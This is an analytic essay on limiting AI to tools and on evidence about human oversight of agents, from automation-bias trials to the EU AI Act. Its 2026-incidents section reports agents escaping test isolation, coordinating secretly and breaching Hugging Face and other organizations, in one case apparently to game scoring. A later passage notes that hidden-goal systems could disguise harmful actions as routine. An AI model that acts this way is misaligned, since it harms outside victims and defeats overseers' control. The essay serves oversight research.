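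A company can escape a national licensing system by moving abroad, so Aguirre also wants international limits on computation. He suggests starting with caps of 10^27 operations for the total computation behind a model's output and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain, because only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that would need 100 times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in about five years.

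Governments also have an incentive to break such agreements. Suppose agents would bring each of two rival countries $3 trillion more than tools would, but each country that deploys them imposes an expected loss of $2 trillion on itself and the same on its rival. Each country gains $1 trillion by deploying agents, whatever the other does. If both deploy them, each loses $4 trillion to gain $3 trillion, so both would be better off with an enforceable treaty. If better tools reduced the advantage of agents to $1.5 trillion, each country would hold back even without a treaty. Bengio and colleagues likewise hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make global rules easier to agree on.

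Aguirre acknowledges that outsiders have rarely stopped a major power from developing a technology it strongly wanted. He hopes instead that the United States and China will each decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and then use a treaty to verify that the other isn't building it.

### How tools become agents

Verification would be difficult because so little separates a tool from an agent. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI whom Gwern quotes, described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it. An agent carries out the action it calculates. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can leave out the last step, but other programmers can add it back.

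Bengio and colleagues admit that Scientist AI could be turned into an agent. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do next, have ordinary software carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. The system might even suggest the change. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be its owner's most effective resource, so the best plan it can propose may be to use the AI as an agent.

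An assistive AI therefore remains a tool only as long as whoever controls it maintains the limits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and cut off customers who build forbidden agents. Once it publishes the model, anyone can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block answers that are too likely to cause harm, but they say technical measures also need the support of laws and treaties.

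Assistive AI also brings autonomous AI closer by speeding up AI research. Aguirre noted in 2025 that major companies were already using AI assistance to develop new models, and Bengio and colleagues list research on superintelligence as one of three main uses for Scientist AI. If assistants made AI researchers 50 percent more productive, the middle of Sytsma's range, work that would have taken 12 years would take eight. Governments would have four fewer years to negotiate, though the same assistants could speed up safety research too.

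*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that better planning tools would make the first influential agents more dangerous. It also mentions the possibility of speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while the tools are still weak. Speeding up would make sense only if agents were going to be built anyway, and it would give up the time that advocates of tool AI hope to gain.

### Losing control gradually

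People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, even if each step toward automation looks sensible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also warns of risks that "don't require any single AI system to behave badly", including concentrated power and overdependence on machines.

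Suppose managers at an insurer must approve every price an AI system recommends. The recommendations are usually right, a manager who rejects one has to justify the decision, and competitors who approve faster win customers. After a few years the managers may approve everything. They would still have the authority to refuse, but would no longer know enough to use it well. The AI here has no goals and takes no action, so restricting it to advice would change nothing. Aguirre makes a related point about superhuman systems, calling it "disingenuous" to speak of advice if people can't understand the reasons behind it.

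The first premise is therefore incomplete. Gradual disempowerment would leave more time to respond than a sudden loss of control, and voters and managers could in principle take back decisions they had handed to AI. Doing so would get harder as they lost the necessary skills and as falling behind competitors became more damaging.

### Wage goals and safety goals

Economists who favor augmentation want AI to make human expertise more valuable, while advocates of tool AI want people to be able to stop an AI system. An application can meet either goal without meeting the other.

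| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes expertise more valuable | Simulator that trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft | Agent that searches old claims and sends suspected fraud to human investigators |
| Makes expertise less valuable | Headset that lets untrained people repair airliners | Agent that settles claims without approval |

Protecting jobs and lowering catastrophic risk also call for different policies. Taxing labor and machines equally would remove one reason to automate without limiting what an agent may do. A cap on computation would restrict the largest models, but it wouldn't help translators whose work a small model can do. Aguirre doesn't present his plan as job protection. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if governments prevent artificial general intelligence,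 and he thinks a universal basic income or something similar will probably be necessary.

The two goals overlap in the case of gradual disempowerment. If institutions listen to people because they need them, keeping human expertise valuable protects people's influence as well as their wages. This extends Brynjolfsson's Turing trap from the workplace to society. Requiring one person to approve the work of 20 AI agents would do little to prevent disempowerment, because an insurer following that rule would still no longer need its other 19 claims handlers.

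### What depends on coordination

Aguirre and Bengio make a good case that sudden loss of control requires systems with goals, and that narrow tools and supervised agents could provide many of AI's benefits for years. The third premise is the weakest, because it requires society to build useful tools and also refrain from building dangerous agents. Better designs such as Scientist AI may solve the technical part, but they can't stop a competitor from building an agent or a customer from turning a tool into one.

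Refraining is also harder than it was when Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, because agents have since become far more capable and, as he warns, a capability is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. Keeping the benefits separate from the risks now depends mainly on whether governments can agree on limits and enforce them. Better tools would help by making those limits easier to accept.

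## Evidence on how well human oversight works

Limits on AI agents lower the risk only if someone notices when an agent is about to cross them and can stop it. For a human check to work, the person has to be able to:

1. see the action in time
2. understand it
3. judge it correctly
4. refuse it freely
5. reverse it if it has already taken effect

A human in the loop needs only the first four conditions, because she decides before the AI acts. Monitoring and after-the-fact review also need the fifth. If each of the first four conditions held for 90 percent of harmful actions, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only 66 percent of those actions.

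### Seeing the action in time

Suppose each of an insurer's agents settles six claims an hour and gets 1 percent of them wrong. A claims handler can read six files an hour and catches 80 percent of the errors in the files she reads. The table shows the results over 100 hours.

| Agents per handler | Claims settled | Wrong settlements | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
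| 2 | 1,200 | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 30 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 120 | 4.8 | 115.2 |

With 20 times as many agents, the handler misses 96 times as many errors, because she reads only one file in 20. She could open every file by spending 30 seconds on each instead of 10 minutes, but she would catch a smaller share of the errors in each one. To keep the number of missed errors at 1.2, the 20 agents could get no more than one claim in 9,600 wrong.

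Many companies avoid this problem by keeping their agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

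### Understanding what the agent did

A reviewer usually learns what an agent did from a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such records work. Twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. They could edit its plan, read each step, look at screenshots and take over the browser, and the agent needed their approval for irreversible actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. In one, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

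Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but a clearer display can evidently make people trust an agent more without making them better at checking it.

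Supervisors can also take steps before an agent starts that make its work easier to follow. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. Someone who helped write the plan can compare the result with it, though these interviews can't show how many more errors that person would catch.

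### Judging the result correctly

Research on automation bias began long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed overreliance on machines to people turning their attention elsewhere when a machine seems to have a task under control.

Recent trials have found similar problems with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. After adjustment, these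 physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap on them averaged 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect good advice helping one group of physicians rather than bad advice misleading the other. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who has to catch an AI's mistakes.

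In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the supervision of a coding agent more directly. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that violated one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

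Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent almost twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the defect, no doubt partly because repairs take time. An employer could therefore learn more from how long a reviewer spent on a file than from how confident the reviewer felt.

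Experiments may exaggerate automation bias if participants have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own field. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. The physicians in Pakistan were experts too, but they were diagnosing written cases, and nobody would be harmed if they were wrong. People may well be more careful with their own patients or company's code.

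A second opinion from other AI models can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a colored rating that combined the judgments of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is good evidence that AI can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful results, at least where the models don't make the same mistakes.

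### Staying alert when errors are rare

The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, including two where automatic checks exposed the defect. In most companies, reviewers encounter errors far less often. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes older research on vigilance, which found that people get worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer and as they spend longer watching for them. Operators also check a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

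In the programming experiment, people's alertness may have faded quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

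If the insurer's 20 agents got one claim in 9,600 wrong, a handler who read six files an hour would come across a wrong settlement about once every 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time reading. She probably wouldn't still catch 80 percent of the errors.

False alarms make this worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer flags 80 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones. She would flag about 51 of every 1,000 actions, and only about one flag in 63 would be correct. Her colleagues would soon stop taking her warnings seriously, and she might stop raising them.

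*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output and checking whether people catch them. If the insurer planted an error in 1 percent of files, a handler who read 240 files a week would see two or three, and her employer would learn how many she missed. This feedback may also improve her work. In the programming experiment, people fixed 28 percent of silent defects before seeing how their first three solutions turned out and 51 percent afterward, though practice may explain some of the improvement. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks and adding steps that make them think before they approve.

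### Being free to refuse

A reviewer who spots a problem still has to act on it, and approving is usually less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably.

Employers also make it harder to refuse. If the insurer expects a handler to get through six files an hour and each refusal requires half an hour of phone calls, one refusal puts her three files behind. Reviewers who face a growing queue may approve work without checking it, as at the software company that merged about a third of its changes without human review. A handler's right to refuse is more useful if her employer doesn't count the time against her.

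### Reversing what has already happened

A stop button halts an agent but doesn't undo what it has already done. An insurer can correct a database entry from a backup, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and it can't unsend a customer's medical file.

How easily people can reverse an action is a good guide to which actions need approval in advance. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking every action would take 33 hours a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would take 16 minutes. For this to work, software has to recognize irreversible actions reliably and also catch harmful plans made up of steps that each look reversible.

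Requiring human approval has advantages even when reviewers make mistakes. Waiting for approval slows an agent down, but it also keeps the agent from taking thousands of harmful actions before anyone notices. Approval also leaves a record of who allowed what, which helps investigators and gives reviewers examples to learn from. These advantages are greatest when decisions are few, reviewers have time to think about them, and people can still correct the mistakes that get through.

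### Green's critique and Article 14

Lawmakers often require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents on algorithms in government, such as the risk scores that some judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the employees who operate the algorithms.

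The newer experiments support Green's first point, though catching 39 percent of defects is still better than catching none. His second point explains how imperfect oversight could be worse than none. If reviewers stop 39 percent of harmful decisions, but an agency uses an algorithm for twice as many cases because they are there, about a fifth more harmful decisions take effect than with no reviewers (2 × 0.61 = 1.22).

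Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. His proposal concerns government, but a company could also test its reviewers before it gives an AI agent access to customers' money.

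The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this than many of the policies Green criticized. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The law doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

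These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough. The physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and the programmers knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, yet both groups accepted many errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, if an insurer gives each handler 20 agents to watch, the agents' developer can't solve the resulting problem with a warning.

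Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively." *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive tests of whether oversight works. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they need a test with real overseers and realistic errors to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

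### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

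OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents, and it did not identify them as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. Having a person approve every message would have been impractical, since 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours. Having a person approve every connection to an outside system might have been feasible, because agents in an isolated test should need few or none. But that would have required software that could detect such connections when the isolation failed.

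Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the first of which took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Requiring approval for each action might not have helped, because a reviewer who thought the test was properly closed off would have had little reason to object to an attack.

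The UK AI Security Institute found related behavior in simulated tests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of Astra completed an attack on forbidden targets in 29.2 percent of runs, although nobody had asked for one, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking, so the tests show what the model may do without them, but not whether a human supervisor would have noticed.

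### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

The most systematic review of the research, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), reached a less alarming conclusion than these incidents suggest. It examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, and assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

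| Property | Uuk and colleagues' judgment |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible |

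"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points toward the property but has serious limitations. The term describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The most common limitation is that experiments take place in artificial settings, and none of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic enough experiment for the most dangerous properties.

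The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't conflict with the incidents of 2026. The break-ins supply some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lacked, because the victims were real and the agents acted outside their limits. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test scored the agents, which is closer to reward hacking than to self-preservation.

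The incidents are weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control. They happened in tests of hacking, where developers encourage behavior that would be out of place in an insurer's claims office. OpenAI was also able to begin containing its agents once it knew what they were doing. The delay is the most worrying part, because a more capable system could do far more damage in a week.

Uuk and colleagues focus on power-seeking AI systems and leave out gradual disempowerment, so their review is not evidence that gradual disempowerment is a small risk.

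### What controls cost developers

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products with AI agents. Seven had limited their agents' autonomy by requiring people to confirm, approve or revise actions. Fifteen had replaced some of the agent's choices with fixed steps or output formats. Others had restricted the agent's tools or given it easier problems.

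All these controls make agents less useful. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that controls require. Seventeen worried that the controls were unreliable, often because the controls themselves used language models. Some had designed actions so that people could undo them, but two pointed out that this isn't always possible.

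In the interviews, developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success, and they were reluctant to accept controls that delayed the product or made it less useful. This is a reason to doubt that firms will adopt strong oversight voluntarily, though the interviews come from a single company and don't measure how much value the controls destroyed.

### When approval lowers the risk and when it assigns blame

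A human reviewer is most likely to lower the risk of losing control of an agent when the agent needs permission for only a few consequential actions, such as connecting to an outside network, spending a large sum or changing its own permissions. The reviewer then has time to examine each request. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a bank's record of a payment, because an agent's log can be wrong. One log listed three items in a cart that held two. She must be able to refuse without much penalty, and the agent must wait for her decision before acting. Her employer can learn how far to rely on her by testing her with planted errors.

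Even then, approval is better suited to catching mistakes than deception. The errors in these experiments were ordinary defects or wrong diagnoses, and no AI system was trying to hide them. A system with hidden goals could present a harmful action as routine, and people who miss 61 percent of ordinary defects would probably miss a larger share of actions disguised this way. Developers also need limits that don't depend on a reviewer's judgment, such as withholding access to tools the agent doesn't need.

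Approval does little except assign blame when a person must approve hundreds of actions an hour, sees only the agent's own summary, or gets into trouble for delays. Suppose the insurer's handler approves 500 overnight settlements before 9 a.m. and one is fraudulent. Her name is on the approval, although she had no realistic chance of finding the fraud. The developers at IBM disagreed about who should answer for such failures. One considered the agent "just a tool" and would blame the office worker who used it, while another thought it would be wrong to fire an employee for an agent's mistake.
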